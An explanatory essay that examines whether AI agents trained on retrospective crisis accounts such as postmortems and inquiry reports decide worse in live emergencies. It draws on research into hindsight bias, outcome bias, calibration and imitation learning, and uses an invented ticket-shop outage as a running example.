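# Whether hindsight-heavy crisis text impairs AI agents in live emergencies

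## What exactly is claimed, and what would count as impairment?

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from large collections of text. Much of the writing about wars, epidemics, medical emergencies and computer outages comes from people who already knew how the event had ended, such as historians, inquiry panels and engineers explaining a failure the week after. Some people infer that AI systems trained on such text will do badly in a live emergency, because they will be overconfident or will predict that it will end as a famous earlier one did. Others reply that models learn to handle uncertainty from other material, that companies feed live data to the systems they deploy, and that human experts learn from past cases too.

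### Models, training and agents

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. In pretraining, developers adjust the model's internal numbers over billions of passages so that the tokens that actually came next get a higher probability. Those passages contain nothing about events after a certain date, called the model's knowledge cutoff. In post-training, developers then train the model on sample answers, ratings of its own answers, and tasks with checkable results, which shapes how it answers and acts.

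An agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as search engines and databases. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes substantial progress in agents that complete longer tasks with less human oversight. Scaffolding is the software around the model that gives it tools, retrieved documents, live data and rules for acting. *Diviner* (Ghosh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent at Meta that looks for the causes of faults in the company's recommendation and ranking systems. The agent has helped with several thousand incidents. Its scaffolding selects the tools each part of the investigation may use, stores every observation with its source and time range, and leaves repairs to human engineers.

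A retrospective account is a text about an event by someone who knew its outcome, such as a history, an inquiry report or a postmortem (the review that engineers write after a failure). A contemporaneous record is written during the event by someone who doesn't know the outcome, such as a log, a dispatch or a situation report.

### One outage, told twice

Suppose the checkout page of an online ticket shop starts to fail one Monday morning. Twelve minutes in, the on-call engineer's log looks like this:

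- 09:14. Alert. 18% of payments failing, normally under 1%.
- 09:17. All regions. Payment provider's status page shows "degraded performance". Have asked them.
- 09:20. New checkout code went out at 08:50. Roll it back? Costs us 20 minutes of sales. Waiting to hear from the provider first.
- 09:23. Database connections near the limit. Cause or symptom?
- 09:26. Failures down to 11%, nobody knows why. Provider, release, attack: all still possible.

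The postmortem, nine days later, runs as follows:

> At 09:10 a scheduled report locked the orders table. Checkout requests queued behind the lock, used up the database connections and failed. Connection counts showed the problem by 09:23, but the team did not stop the report until 09:51. We now run the report at night and have added an alert on connection counts.

The second telling adds a cause and an ending, and it begins four minutes before anyone noticed anything. It also presents one line of the log as the signal that mattered. At 09:23, a high connection count fitted a slow payment provider, a faulty release or a flood of hostile traffic about as well as it fitted a locked table. The second telling leaves out the provider's status page, the release, the rollback that the team considered and put off, and the unexplained dip in failures. The cause is an example of privileged information,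 which the author had but whoever must act at minute 12 will not have.

The phrase "did not stop the report until 09:51" is faintly reproachful, and it invites hindsight bias, the tendency to judge an outcome as more foreseeable once it is known. Outcome bias is the related error of judging a decision by how it turned out instead of by what people knew when they made it. The decision to wait for the provider does not appear in the postmortem, but it would look careless there if the new release had been at fault.

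Dekker (2002), in *Reconstructing human contributions to accidents*, found this kind of selection in real accident reports. Investigators of a 1995 airliner crash near Cali, Colombia, attributed the crew's errors to haste, citing remarks the pilots had made over more than half an hour. Dekker objects that each remark had its own context and that the investigators supplied the connection between them. The manufacturer listed the instruments that would have shown the crew they were turning towards the mountains, but it became clear only after the crash which instruments were critical.

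Some retrospective accounts are less tidy. Google has published both a live record and a postmortem of an invented outage, in which a search service for Shakespeare's works collapses after a new sonnet is discovered. The timeline in the live record, *Example Incident State Document*, begins with the alarms at 14:55. The timeline in *Example Postmortem* begins at 14:51, with the news report about the sonnet, and the postmortem identifies a software leak that is not in the live record. But it also includes an order-of-magnitude error that the team made during the recovery and a list of the places where they were lucky. Prince (2025) describes a real case in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*. Cloudflare's engineers at first suspected an attack, partly because the network kept recovering and failing again, and partly because the company's status page, hosted elsewhere, coincidentally went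 down at the same time. Prince reports both false leads, but only after telling the reader that there was no attack.

PagerDuty's *The Blameless Postmortem*, a guide for engineers, recommends starting the timeline before the incident and working forward. *BAIT* (2026), a benchmark of bias in news writing, counts a text as hindsight-biased only if it presents the outcome as having been obvious. An article does not qualify if it reports how analysts disagreed at the time and then which of them proved right. So "retrospective" describes when an author wrote, and the amount of hindsight in retrospective texts varies a good deal.

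### Three versions of the claim

The first version of the claim is that hindsight-heavy text makes agents overconfident. For example, the evidence at minute 12 might support a 30% chance that the new release is to blame, but an agent trained on accounts with clear causes puts it at 90%. *Hindsight Bias* (Roese and Vohs, 2012) names overconfidence and fixation on a single cause as consequences of the bias in people.

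Outcome anchoring, the second version, means expecting a new crisis to follow the course of a remembered one more closely than the evidence warrants. An agent could do this even while stating modest confidence, by checking the old cause first and the others late. Ghosh and colleagues warn that a full postmortem can bias an agent "toward a previous cause", so they give Diviner a condensed summary of each past incident, which it may use only to suggest explanations that current evidence must then confirm. Their warning comes from operating the system, and they did not measure the size of the effect. It concerns reports that an agent retrieves during an incident. Whether reports absorbed in training have the same effect is a separate question.

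In the third version, the agent gathers too little information before it acts. A postmortem immediately gives the reader the decisive fact, which a person on call would have to look for. *From Search to Decision* (2026), a survey of how models learn to seek information, distinguishes recognizing uncertainty, deciding to look something up, and estimating whether the search is worthwhile. An agent could therefore state its uncertainty accurately and still stop searching too soon.

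Ling (2026), in *From Hindsight to Foresight*, measured something close to this in simulated diagnosis. The model, GPT-5.5, requested facts about a patient one at a time, and after three requests its diagnosis was right in 33.1% of 181 cases. Ling then showed it each completed case without the diagnosis, had it pick out the most useful facts, and asked for a new diagnosis from the top three. Accuracy rose to 73.5%. Part of the gain came from having more facts, because many of the original requests repeated an earlier one or matched nothing in the case, and three requests yielded only 2.09 new facts on average. But the hindsight selection still reached 63.0% when the number of facts was held equal, so most of the gain came from which facts were chosen.

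That is a large gap, but 73.5% is not a fair target for anyone at a bedside, because the model that made the selection was given information about which tests had revealing results. Ling also did not vary the training text, so the experiment shows that the behavior exists but not what causes it.

### Putting a number on overconfidence

Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches how often the statements prove true. For a well-calibrated forecaster, about 30% of the events given a 30% chance happen. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome over many forecasts, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A lower score is better.

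Take ten alarms, of which three grow into major outages, and three agents that forecast them.

| Agent | Forecast | Calculation | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% for every alarm | (3 × 0.01 + 7 × 0.81) / 10 | 0.57 |
| B | 30% for every alarm | (3 × 0.49 + 7 × 0.09) / 10 | 0.21 |
| C | 60% for five alarms, including the three serious ones; 0% for the rest | (3 × 0.16 + 2 × 0.36 + 5 × 0) / 10 | 0.12 |

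Agent A is badly overconfident. B and C are both perfectly calibrated, but B doesn't help in deciding which alarm to deal with first. Unlike B, C also has discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to the events that do happen. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) uses the Brier score as an overall measure, then splits it into calibration and discrimination.

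The split matters most for rare events, such as disasters. *Knowing the Store* (2026), a study of memory systems for agents, includes a baseline forecaster who always answers 5.95% for an event that occurs 5.95% of the time. This forecaster has a calibration error of zero and a Brier score of 0.0560. An agent that dismissed every alarm as "probably nothing" could get similar scores until a real disaster occurred.

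### The chain the claim needs

For hindsight in old accounts to harm an agent in a new emergency, five things have to be true.

1. Retrospective accounts carry hindsight that contemporaneous records lack.
2. Training passes it on to the model.
3. It survives post-training.
4. It survives the live information that the scaffolding supplies.
5. It makes the agent's decisions worse.

*Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?* (Zhu, Li and Mao, 2026) measures hindsight in written accounts of medical emergencies. Four language models were given different write-ups of the same 1,053 emergency patients and asked to choose a diagnosis from a list of 50 groups. They were right 25.4% of the time with a reconstruction of what the hospital had on record at arrival, 39.7% with summaries of the kind that test builders derive from later notes, and 45.3% with the histories in discharge papers.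 Deleting the names of diseases did not change the gap, so the clues lie in the choice and wording of symptoms. Zhu and colleagues call the gap an upper bound on hindsight, because the arrival record lacks the doctor's first interview and some of the extra detail may have been available at the time.

It is harder to say how much of this reaches a model. *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026), a survey, finds that nobody has measured how much narrative text pretraining data contain, and that for most models outsiders cannot tell whether a given text was included. It is only a guess, though a reasonable one, that most accounts of crises in training data are retrospective.

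Models do learn outcomes from their training text. In *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave Llama-3.3-70B the company name Kodak and the date July 29, 2020, with no news, and asked whether the share price rose or fell. The model assigned "up" a probability of about 0.9999. Kodak had announced a $765 million government loan the day before, and its shares rose by as much as 318%. *Hindcast* (2026), a method for testing forecasts on past events, gives another example: a model asked today who wins the 2022 World Cup names Argentina with near-certainty, because its training text includes articles from after the tournament.

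But a live emergency happens after the model's knowledge cutoff, so the model has no outcome to recall. In tests by Gao and colleagues, the model almost stopped naming a direction for dates after its cutoff and answered "unknown", which the question expressly allowed. The claim therefore requires some habit to carry over to new events, such as a tendency to favor single causes or a general expectation that early signs are clear. Evidence that models memorize outcomes does not establish that they pick up such a habit, though proponents often treat it as if it does.

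There is a similar gap at post-training. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) compares versions of OLMo 2, an open model, that had and had not trained on certain documents, and applies the same post-training to both. About nine tenths of the raw statistical trace of those documents remained afterwards. But a detectable trace of a document is very different from a habit of judgment, which is what post-training is meant to change.

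Live information can also correct a model's wrong expectations. In the ticket shop, a tool that lists the jobs running on the database would reveal the locked table whatever the model expected to find, provided the agent calls it. An agent that gathers too little information could miss that correction.

Last, less accurate probabilities do not always lead to worse decisions. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026), on emergency triage, separates the probability of an event from the harm from each kind of error, and notes that protocols for strokes and sepsis deliberately accept false alarms. Suppose that rolling back a release costs 20 minutes of sales and leaving a faulty one in place costs 100. Rolling back is then the better choice whenever the chance that the release is at fault exceeds 20%. An agent that puts the chance at 90% and one that puts it at a well-founded 30% would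 both roll back. If a rollback instead costs 50 minutes of sales, the threshold rises to 50% and only the overconfident agent rolls back, even though the release is probably sound.

### Impaired compared with what?

"Impaired" is a comparison, and the claim changes with the other side of it.

The most direct test compares a model trained on hindsight-heavy text with one trained on the same quantity of contemporaneous records of the same events, with the same post-training. If the second model does better in live emergencies, hindsight in the text is a plausible explanation. The comparison is still confounded, because postmortems are also better written than logs and more explicit about causes, and a log that breaks off at minute 12 doesn't show which remedy worked.

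Comparing a model trained on postmortems with one trained on no crisis text would test whether postmortems do harm on balance, and they may well not. Roese and Vohs point out that knowledge gained in hindsight helps people act in the present and plan for the future, and misleads them mainly when they judge the past. An agent that has never seen a locked table in training may take longer to consider that possibility. It is quite possible that a model trained on postmortems would do worse than one trained on logs but better than one trained on neither. In that case, it would be sensible to add logs and keep the postmortems.

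Comparing the agent with a human helps us decide whether to deploy it. At Meta, incidents in which engineers used Diviner took about 52% less time from detection to mitigation, though Ghosh and colleagues caution that the types of incident and the staffing may also have differed. A result like that can justify using an agent, but it doesn't show whether different training text would have made the agent better. The human engineers have also read plenty of postmortems, so they can't serve as a baseline without exposure to hindsight-heavy text.

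No study published by early December 2026 appears to have trained matched models on the two kinds of account and tested them in live emergencies, though several come close. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) tests finished models on a war that began after their training cutoffs, but does not vary their training data. *Hierarchical Agentic Incident Response with Digital-Twin-Validated Attack Inference* (2026) trains a model for emergencies on about 68,000 security incidents and the responses to them, but it uses a single training collection, so it cannot separate the effects of the two kinds of account. *What Language Models Add to Healthcare-Equity Rankings* (2026) studies investment rather than emergencies. It has current models and a rater trained on data from before 2020 score identical text, to check whether knowledge of later events explains the scores.

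*DatedGPT* (2026) is the nearest in design. It is a family of twelve small models, each trained from scratch on text up to the end of a different year from 2013 to 2024. Models whose training text covered the period tested were significantly better at predicting share prices than those whose text did not. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) lists other such families, and *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) presents a model with 7.24 billion parameters and no training text from after 1913. These projects show that researchers can limit a model's information by date, but a cutoff does not remove text written in hindsight. A model with a 1913 cutoff has no information about the First World War, yet its training text can include many histories of the Franco-Prussian War by people who knew who had won.

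A matched test would need many events described both as they unfolded and in hindsight. *SLS-Bench* (2026), a test of how well models summarize incident logs, pairs 90 real postmortems with logs. That is very few for training a model, and the logs are synthetic. *SLS-Bench* constructed them from the finished postmortems, when the cause was already known.

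## Do people who learn from after-the-fact accounts decide worse in live emergencies?

Psychologists have studied the effects of hindsight since the 1970s. Their experiments show that knowing how an event ended changes people's view of how it looked beforehand, and that this distortion can pass from a writer to a reader through a text. Far fewer studies test whether people then make worse decisions in the next emergency, and research on training suggests that reviewing past events usually helps.

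### One war with four endings

Fischhoff (2003, a reprint of a 1975 paper) gave students in Israel a 150-word passage about a war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. The passage stopped before the outcome. One group estimated the chances of four possible endings. Four other groups read the same passage with an added sentence that presented a different ending to each group as what had really happened. Fischhoff chose an obscure war so that nobody would notice that three of the four sentences were false.

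| Ending | Average estimate with no ending given | Average estimate by those who read that it happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

He repeated the design with a near-riot in Atlanta in 1967 and with two psychotherapy patients. In all 24 comparisons, students who had read that an ending happened rated it as more likely than students who hadn't, by 10.8 percentage points on average. Reading the ending roughly doubled the odds students gave it, and had the most influence when the ending otherwise seemed improbable, as most disasters do beforehand. But only 2.1% of the students who had read an ending gave it a probability of 100%.

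The students also rated the importance of each detail in the passage on a seven-point scale. One detail was that British officers became cautious only after some sharp defeats. Students who had read of a British victory rated it 5.78 on average, compared with 4.11 for those who had read of a Gurkha victory and 4.28 for those given no ending. Knowing the outcome similarly made the database connections in the ticket shop's postmortem seem more important.

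It can be reasonable to raise an estimate after learning the outcome. Fischhoff imagines a judge who has seen four wars just like this one, two of which the Gurkhas won. If they win a fifth, the judge should rate their chances higher next time. The mistake is to believe that the evidence already pointed to that outcome. To test for this mistake, Fischhoff asked 80 more students to answer as they would have without knowing the ending, and the reported endings still gained 9.2 points. Another 94 students guessed the answers of people who did not know the ending, and the gain was 8.7 points. Neither gain was significantly below the original 10.8, so telling students to ignore the ending made little difference.

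Attempts to replicate hindsight bias have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of repeated experiments, lists one success and two failures. The success, from 2021, had 890 participants and found an average difference of 0.60 standard deviations. The failures date from 2024 and 2025. Other evidence is plentiful, as Roese and Vohs count more than 800 papers on hindsight bias, but the effect varies. In *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, people's memories of their own expectations shifted towards the outcome, yet they rated the outcome as less foreseeable and less inevitable than before they knew it. Salmen, Ermark and Fiedler (2022), in *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, found that estimates came down again when they asked people for a hindsight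 judgment first and a foresight judgment afterwards, so people can recover some of the lost uncertainty, at least when asked for it.

### Sound decisions that ended badly

Hindsight bias concerns how likely an outcome seemed, while outcome bias can affect how people judge a decision even when they know the exact chances. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, described a 55-year-old man whose doctor decided on a bypass operation. The operation would relieve his chest pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients die from it. Twenty students rated the decision on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). Their average rating was 0.85 when the man survived and −0.05 when he died. Across seven such pairs of cases, the average gap was 0.70.

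Baron and Hershey also used gambles decided by a fair roulette wheel, because the students might have suspected that the doctor knew something they did not. A man could take $200 or an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, participants rated the choice to gamble at 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost. They also rated the choice to take the $200 higher when the gamble would have paid nothing (15.1) than when it would have paid out (9.3).

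Baron and Hershey asked eight of the twenty students in the first experiment whether outcomes should count in judging a decision. Seven said no and one was unsure. Four of the eight believed they had ignored the outcomes, but all four had given higher ratings to the decisions that ended well.

Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass case with 692 people online and found effect sizes from 0.77 to 1.1, compared with 0.21 to 0.53 in the original. The difference in design probably explains much of the increase. The students in 1988 saw both endings, and many remembered their first rating and repeated it, whereas each online participant saw only one ending. Seeing one ending is closer to real life, because a reader of an inquiry report never sees the version in which the same decision worked. The bias also appeared among people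 who had said that outcomes should not count, with an effect size of 0.64.

A team could draw a bad lesson from this. If the new release had been at fault in the ticket shop, the team might have adopted a rule to roll back every recent release immediately, although one incident is little evidence of how often releases are at fault.

Outcomes do become informative over many similar decisions. Baron and Hershey compare this to learning the share of red cards in a pack by drawing from it. But inquiry reports are not random draws because, as they point out, people do not usually hold inquiries into policies that turned out well. Someone who reads a hundred reports will read about many engineers who waited and regretted it, and few who waited and were right. Reading more reports does not fix this, because they were all selected in the same way.

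Outcomes affect judgments about people less. In a further experiment, Baron and Hershey asked participants to predict each doctor's future competence on a scale from 0 to 100, and used only the answers of those who thought outcomes were irrelevant to it. Doctors whose decisions had ended well scored higher in five of six pairs. The gap was 11.6 points in one pair and less than 3 in the others.

### From the writer to the reader

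Participants in these experiments read the outcome in a sentence or two, but people who learn from the past read whole accounts, in which a writer has also chosen what to include. Wikipedia is a good place to study those choices because it stores every earlier version of each article.

*I knew it all along*, a dissertation by Ina von der Beck, includes a 2017 study with Aileen Oeberst and others of German Wikipedia articles related to 33 events. The researchers took the last version of each article from before the event, the first version that mentioned it, and the version from eight weeks later. Raters then judged how strongly each version suggested that the event was going to happen. Most of the articles, including those on elections, sports and scientific discoveries, showed no sign of hindsight bias, but the articles on disasters did. Disasters matter most here, but the sample included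 only five or six of them.

Oeberst, von der Beck and colleagues (2019) followed this up with a state election in *Wikipedia outperforms individuals when it comes to hindsight bias*. Individuals showed hindsight bias about the result, but the Wikipedia article did not, perhaps partly because of Wikipedia's rules on neutrality and sources. So text written after an event does not always carry its author's hindsight.

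Those rules have an obvious gap, however. Within eight weeks of the 2011 accident, the article on the Fukushima nuclear plant had become highly suggestive of a disaster. According to von der Beck, this was mainly because editors had added information that was known before the accident but missing from the article, such as the risks of that type of reactor. Even if each addition was accurate and well sourced, readers would still have come away with the wrong idea of how risky the plant had seemed in 2010.

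Von der Beck also tested whether the bias comes from the writers. She gave 176 people eleven invented newspaper items about a dam in Spain and asked them to write a Wikipedia-style article. Only some of them learned that the dam had collapsed. Raters who did not know which writers these were scored each article from 1 to 5 on how strongly it suggested that a disaster was likely, inevitable and foreseeable. Articles by writers who knew of the collapse averaged 2.49, and the others averaged 1.92. Writers who thought the collapse more likely also tended to write articles that scored higher. Working in groups made no difference.

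Readers adopt some of this distortion. In another of her experiments, 135 people read about a Russian hydroelectric plant, Sayano-Shushenskaya. One group was not told about an accident there, a second was told, and a third was told and also read the Wikipedia article written afterwards. The third group found the accident more inevitable than the second did, with an effect size of 0.62. The differences in how likely and how foreseeable it seemed were smaller and could have been due to chance.

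The results for Fukushima are less consistent. Among 446 people in six countries, those who read the later article rated the accident 1.21 points more likely on an 11-point scale than those who read the earlier one. They also found it more foreseeable, but this time no more inevitable. In a follow-up, the later article raised Americans' likelihood ratings from 6.69 to 7.80 and had no reliable effect on Vietnamese readers. Overall, biased accounts influence readers, but modestly and not on the same measure each time.

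All of these are opinions about an accident that has already happened. Von der Beck did not ask anyone to assess a different dam or run a power plant, so the experiments do not show how people decide in a new emergency. They do support the first step in the argument, that retrospective accounts of disasters can contain hindsight, and they offer a human parallel to the second, that learners absorb it.

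### Does it affect the next decision?

Fischhoff thought that learning from after-the-fact accounts would make people decide worse. When people study the past, he argued, they test the rules they use to anticipate events. If they underestimate how often the past surprised them, they overrate those rules and see no reason to change them.

He supports this with a study of President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972. Before the trips, students estimated the chances of various events, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao. More of the events they considered extremely unlikely took place than their estimates implied. Between two weeks and six months later, the students tried to recall their estimates. Hardly any of the events they remembered calling unlikely had happened, so they could not tell from memory that their forecasts had been badly calibrated.

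Hindsight could plausibly lead to overconfidence this way, but only when a person makes a forecast, learns the result and then misremembers the forecast. Someone who only reads about a crisis has no forecast to misremember. That reader does miss the chance to make a wrong forecast and discover the error. This could be just as harmful, but the Nixon study does not show that it is.

There is little evidence that hindsight bias makes people perform worse in practice. In a frequently cited 2009 study, Biais and Weber measured hindsight bias in investment bankers in London and Frankfurt and found that the more biased bankers performed worse. They argue that people who forget how surprised they were will underestimate how much prices can move. Similarly, an engineer who remembers past outages as predictable may prepare for too narrow a range of causes. But the bankers' result is a correlation,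 and weaker bankers might be more prone to hindsight bias for other reasons, such as a poorer memory for what they had believed. Investment banking is also very different from emergency work, so the finding may not apply there.

There is also evidence on the other side. In a 2023 experiment by Groß, Kreis, Blank and Pachur, reported in *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating*, people estimated values for a set of objects, learned some of the true values, and then tried to recall their first estimates. Their recalled estimates shifted towards the true values, which is hindsight bias, but their estimates for new objects improved. The shift appeared even when they had learned the true values only of other objects of the same kind. On this view, hindsight bias is partly a by-product of successful learning, because people lose track of how little they knew as their knowledge improves.

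If that is right, a person can be strongly biased about the last outage and still be better prepared for the next one. An engineer who now thinks the locked table was obvious will check for locked tables next time. But if the next incident has a different cause, that knowledge is of little use, and the belief that causes are usually obvious could do real damage. Knowing typical values helps people in estimation tasks like the one by Groß and colleagues, so such tasks are unlikely to detect harm from that belief.

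The quality of an account's explanation may affect how much harm the account can do. Roese and Vohs report that hindsight bias is stronger when events form a good story and when the outcome has a straightforward cause. They cite the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who argued that people can accept that the future has many causes and many possible outcomes, but when they look back, they start from one outcome and trace it to a few causes. A surprising outcome strengthens the bias only if people find an explanation that resolves the surprise, and postmortems are written to provide such explanations. According to Roese and Vohs, the best-supported remedy is to make people consider other explanations for what happened. A postmortem could do that by describing the causes the team considered and why they seemed plausible.

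### Debriefs and war stories

Fire services, hospitals and armies routinely review their operations, and research suggests that these reviews help. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli's 2013 meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies, is usually cited for an average performance improvement of about 25% over groups that did not debrief (an effect size of 0.67). Keiser and Arthur's 2021 meta-analysis is cited for an effect size of 0.79. Even if the real effects were half as large, it would be hard to argue that reviewing past events generally makes people worse at handling the next ones.

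But a debrief differs from reading someone else's postmortem because the people in the room took part in the exercise. They can remember what they believed at the time, and a colleague can contradict them if they claim to have known all along. Often they then try again. The studies mostly show what reviewing adds to practice, so we can't infer from them what would happen to someone who read ten thousand reviews without any practice.

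They also don't show that hindsight in a debrief is harmless. *Complexity in simulation-based education*, a paper on training in health care, notes that safety experts often blame hindsight bias for accident reports that teach less than they could. It found only one article on how the bias affects nurses when they reflect on their practice. Debriefs might work because of hindsight or despite it. A commentary published with the reprint of Fischhoff's paper suggests that the purpose of the review matters. Reviewers who try to reconstruct and eliminate the causes of an error depend heavily on an accurate picture of the past. Those who ask what made the work difficult and what information would have helped are less exposed to hindsight bias, although they too can overestimate how noticeable a signal was.

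In 2006, Joung, Hesketh and Neal came closer to testing written accounts. They trained one group of firefighters with case stories that included mistakes by the people in charge and the consequences, and another group with the same stories minus the mistakes. Those who had studied the mistakes did somewhat better on new scenarios. This is direct evidence that after-the-fact stories can help experienced people with unfamiliar incidents, and that some stories help more than others. A report that includes the engineers' false leads, as Cloudflare's does, is probably more useful than one that leaves them out.

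However, both groups read retrospective accounts. Neither worked from a log that stopped at minute 12, so the study doesn't show whether the firefighters would have learned more from incomplete records. Testing the claim about AI agents requires comparing retrospective accounts with incomplete records, and that comparison is still missing for both people and models.

### "Experts learn this way too"

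A common reply to the claim is that doctors, officers and engineers also study past cases, and nobody thinks this makes them dangerous in an emergency. That is broadly right, but the reply leaves out something important about how they learn.

Gary Klein's studies of fireground commanders, which began in the 1980s, are the best-known evidence on how experts decide under pressure. Klein found that the commanders seldom compared several options. They recognized a situation as a familiar type, thought of an action that usually works, imagined how it would go and, if they saw no problem, did it. Their judgment seems to have been built from past cases, but these were largely fires they had attended, where they had to act before they knew how things would end and then saw the result. A commander who expected a fire to be in the kitchen and found it in the basement learned something he couldn't easily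 have learned from a report on a basement fire.

Klein relied heavily on interviews in which commanders described difficult incidents afterwards, when they already knew how the fires had ended. Some of the quick recognition they reported may therefore have been hindsight. For example, a commander who considered three possibilities for half a minute might honestly remember having known at once.

In 2009, Klein and Daniel Kahneman, who had spent much of his career studying errors in human judgment, wrote a paper about when to trust an expert's intuition. They agreed on two conditions. The environment must be regular enough that the available cues indicate what will happen, and the expert must have had enough practice, with prompt and clear feedback, to learn what the cues mean. An expert's confidence is not a reliable guide to whether either condition holds.

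Reading retrospective cases does not satisfy the second condition, because the reader makes no prediction that could fail. It can still teach causes, remedies and unusual dangers, and a doctor who has read about a rare disease is more likely to think of it. The good performance of human experts is therefore evidence that retrospective reading does little harm to people who also have plenty of practice, but it is much weaker evidence about learners who have only the reading.

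Language models can also learn from practice, which is often overlooked in the more pessimistic versions of the claim. In post-training, a model can attempt a simulated incident thousands of times and receive a grade immediately after each attempt. That is far more practice than any commander gets. If the simulations resemble real emergencies, models may meet Kahneman and Klein's second condition better than people do.

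It is difficult to make practice exercises resemble real emergencies, because the material can have hindsight built into it. The synthetic incident logs in *SLS-Bench*, for example, came from finished postmortems. Such a log may contain all the clues that the postmortem's author later found important and few of the irrelevant alarms that would have surrounded them. An agent that practices on it gets accurate feedback, but the exercise is too easy. Grades can also reproduce outcome bias if they reward a correct final diagnosis regardless of whether the agent had good grounds for it at the time. Lucky guesses should average out over many varied exercises, but only if the obvious explanation is wrong or the alarm means nothing in enough of them.

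People on call get those cases without anyone designing them. Most alarms come to nothing, and nobody writes a postmortem about them. An engineer who has been woken by forty false alarms has a sense of how often a high connection count matters, which would be hard to learn from any archive. A model could learn it from complete alarm records, if its developers have them and use them. It won't automatically learn from the incidents it handles after deployment, because developers usually stop training a model before release. They can, however, store its experiences for it to look up or use them in later training.

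The comparison with experts is therefore most reassuring for emergencies that happen often and resolve quickly, such as common software faults or cardiac arrests. Human experience shows that practice and case study work well together for these, and developers can give a model both. The comparison gives very little reassurance about a new kind of epidemic or a war between major powers. Nobody has had repeated practice at those with prompt feedback, so human experts also have to rely on histories. The argument works only if experts decide well in such events, and Kahneman and Klein's conditions give no reason to expect that they do.

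## How could learning from authors who knew the outcome distort a model's decisions?

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the words of texts such as postmortems. Developers can then turn the model into an agent by having it do what the predicted author would do next. This can go wrong when the author had information that the model lacks. Most research on this problem concerns games, robots and mathematics, but the reasoning also applies to emergencies, and some of the expected errors have little to do with overconfidence.

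### Copying an expert who can see more

In imitation learning, a student model learns to match a teacher's behavior. Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, worked out what happens when the teacher has information the student lacks. In one of their examples, a player faces several doors, say four. The first has a combination lock and a prize of 1 point behind it. Of the other three, one gives 2 points and two take away 2 points each, and the good door changes from round to round. The teacher knows which door is good and always opens it. The student doesn't know, so the teacher's choice among the three unlocked doors looks random to it. It learns to choose among them at random and loses two thirds of a point per round on average. It could earn 1 point per round by working out the combination through trial and error, but it doesn't learn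 to do this because the teacher never opens the locked door.

Weihs and colleagues call the difference between the teacher's behavior and the student's the imitation gap. They prove that a student that has learned perfectly from such a teacher behaves like this:

π_student(o) = E[ π_teacher(S) | f(S) = o ]

S is the full situation, f(S) is the part the student can observe, and o is what the student observes. Each π gives a probability for each possible action, and E is an average. The student averages the teacher's behavior over all the situations that look alike to it. Training penalizes the student for giving a low probability to what the teacher did, and the total penalty is smallest when the student's probabilities match the teacher's frequencies. A bigger model or more examples won't help, because the student is already doing what the training rewards.

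In a second example, the goal is at one end of a corridor and the student can see only the squares nearby. A sensible student would walk to one end and turn back if the goal wasn't there. But the teacher knows where the goal is and walks straight to it, so the student never learns to search. Because the teacher goes left half the time and right the other half, the student steps left or right at random until it comes within sight of an end.

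### What this costs in an outage

Suppose that when payments fail at the ticket shop, the cause is a locked table (cause A) in 70% of cases and a faulty release (cause B) in 30%. A check that tells them apart takes 5 minutes. Applying the wrong fix wastes 60 minutes but reveals the true cause. Engineers wrote the shop's postmortems after learning the cause, and their accounts go straight from the symptoms to the right fix. An agent that copies these accounts sees the same symptoms each time, followed by fix A in 70% of them and fix B in 30%.

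| What the agent does | Calculation | Average delay |
|---|---|---|
| Checks first, then applies the right fix | 5 | 5 minutes |
| Always applies fix A | 0.3 × 60 | 18 minutes |
| Copies the authors' mix | (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7) × 60 | 25.2 minutes |

The copying agent applies the wrong fix 42% of the time, although every author it learned from applied the right one. It acts without checking the cause, and it need not be overconfident to do so, since its stated probabilities could be perfectly calibrated at 70% A and 30% B. This mechanism therefore supports the third version of the claim, too little information gathering, but not the first. A test that measured only the agent's stated confidence would miss the problem. If the agent always took the most likely action, the delay would fall to 18 minutes, but the agent would still never check.

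If 40% of the accounts describe the check and the agent runs it equally often, the average delay falls to 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 25.2 = 17.1 minutes. If the check took 20 minutes instead of 5, the best policy would be to skip it and always apply fix A.

Song, Rohatgi and colleagues studied when copying a privileged expert works in *To Distill or Decide?* (2025). They agree that copying cannot encourage actions whose only purpose is to gather information. But when the student's observations nearly reveal the hidden facts and the environment behaves predictably, copying can compete with learning by trial and error. In their experiments with simulated walking robots, copying became less competitive as they added random noise to the motors. The ticket shop would be an easy case if its dashboard displayed a warning about the locked table, because the agent would then see almost everything the author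 knew, but an agent twelve minutes into a confusing outage usually doesn't have that much information.

It also matters whose actions a model copies. The engineers in a postmortem acted without knowing the cause, which its author knew when writing. If the postmortem reports what they did, a model can learn from it how people act under uncertainty. For example, the team might suspect the payment provider, wait, find nothing and then look at the database. The ticket shop's postmortem reports no such detours, so a model can copy little besides the author's direct route from symptom to cause.

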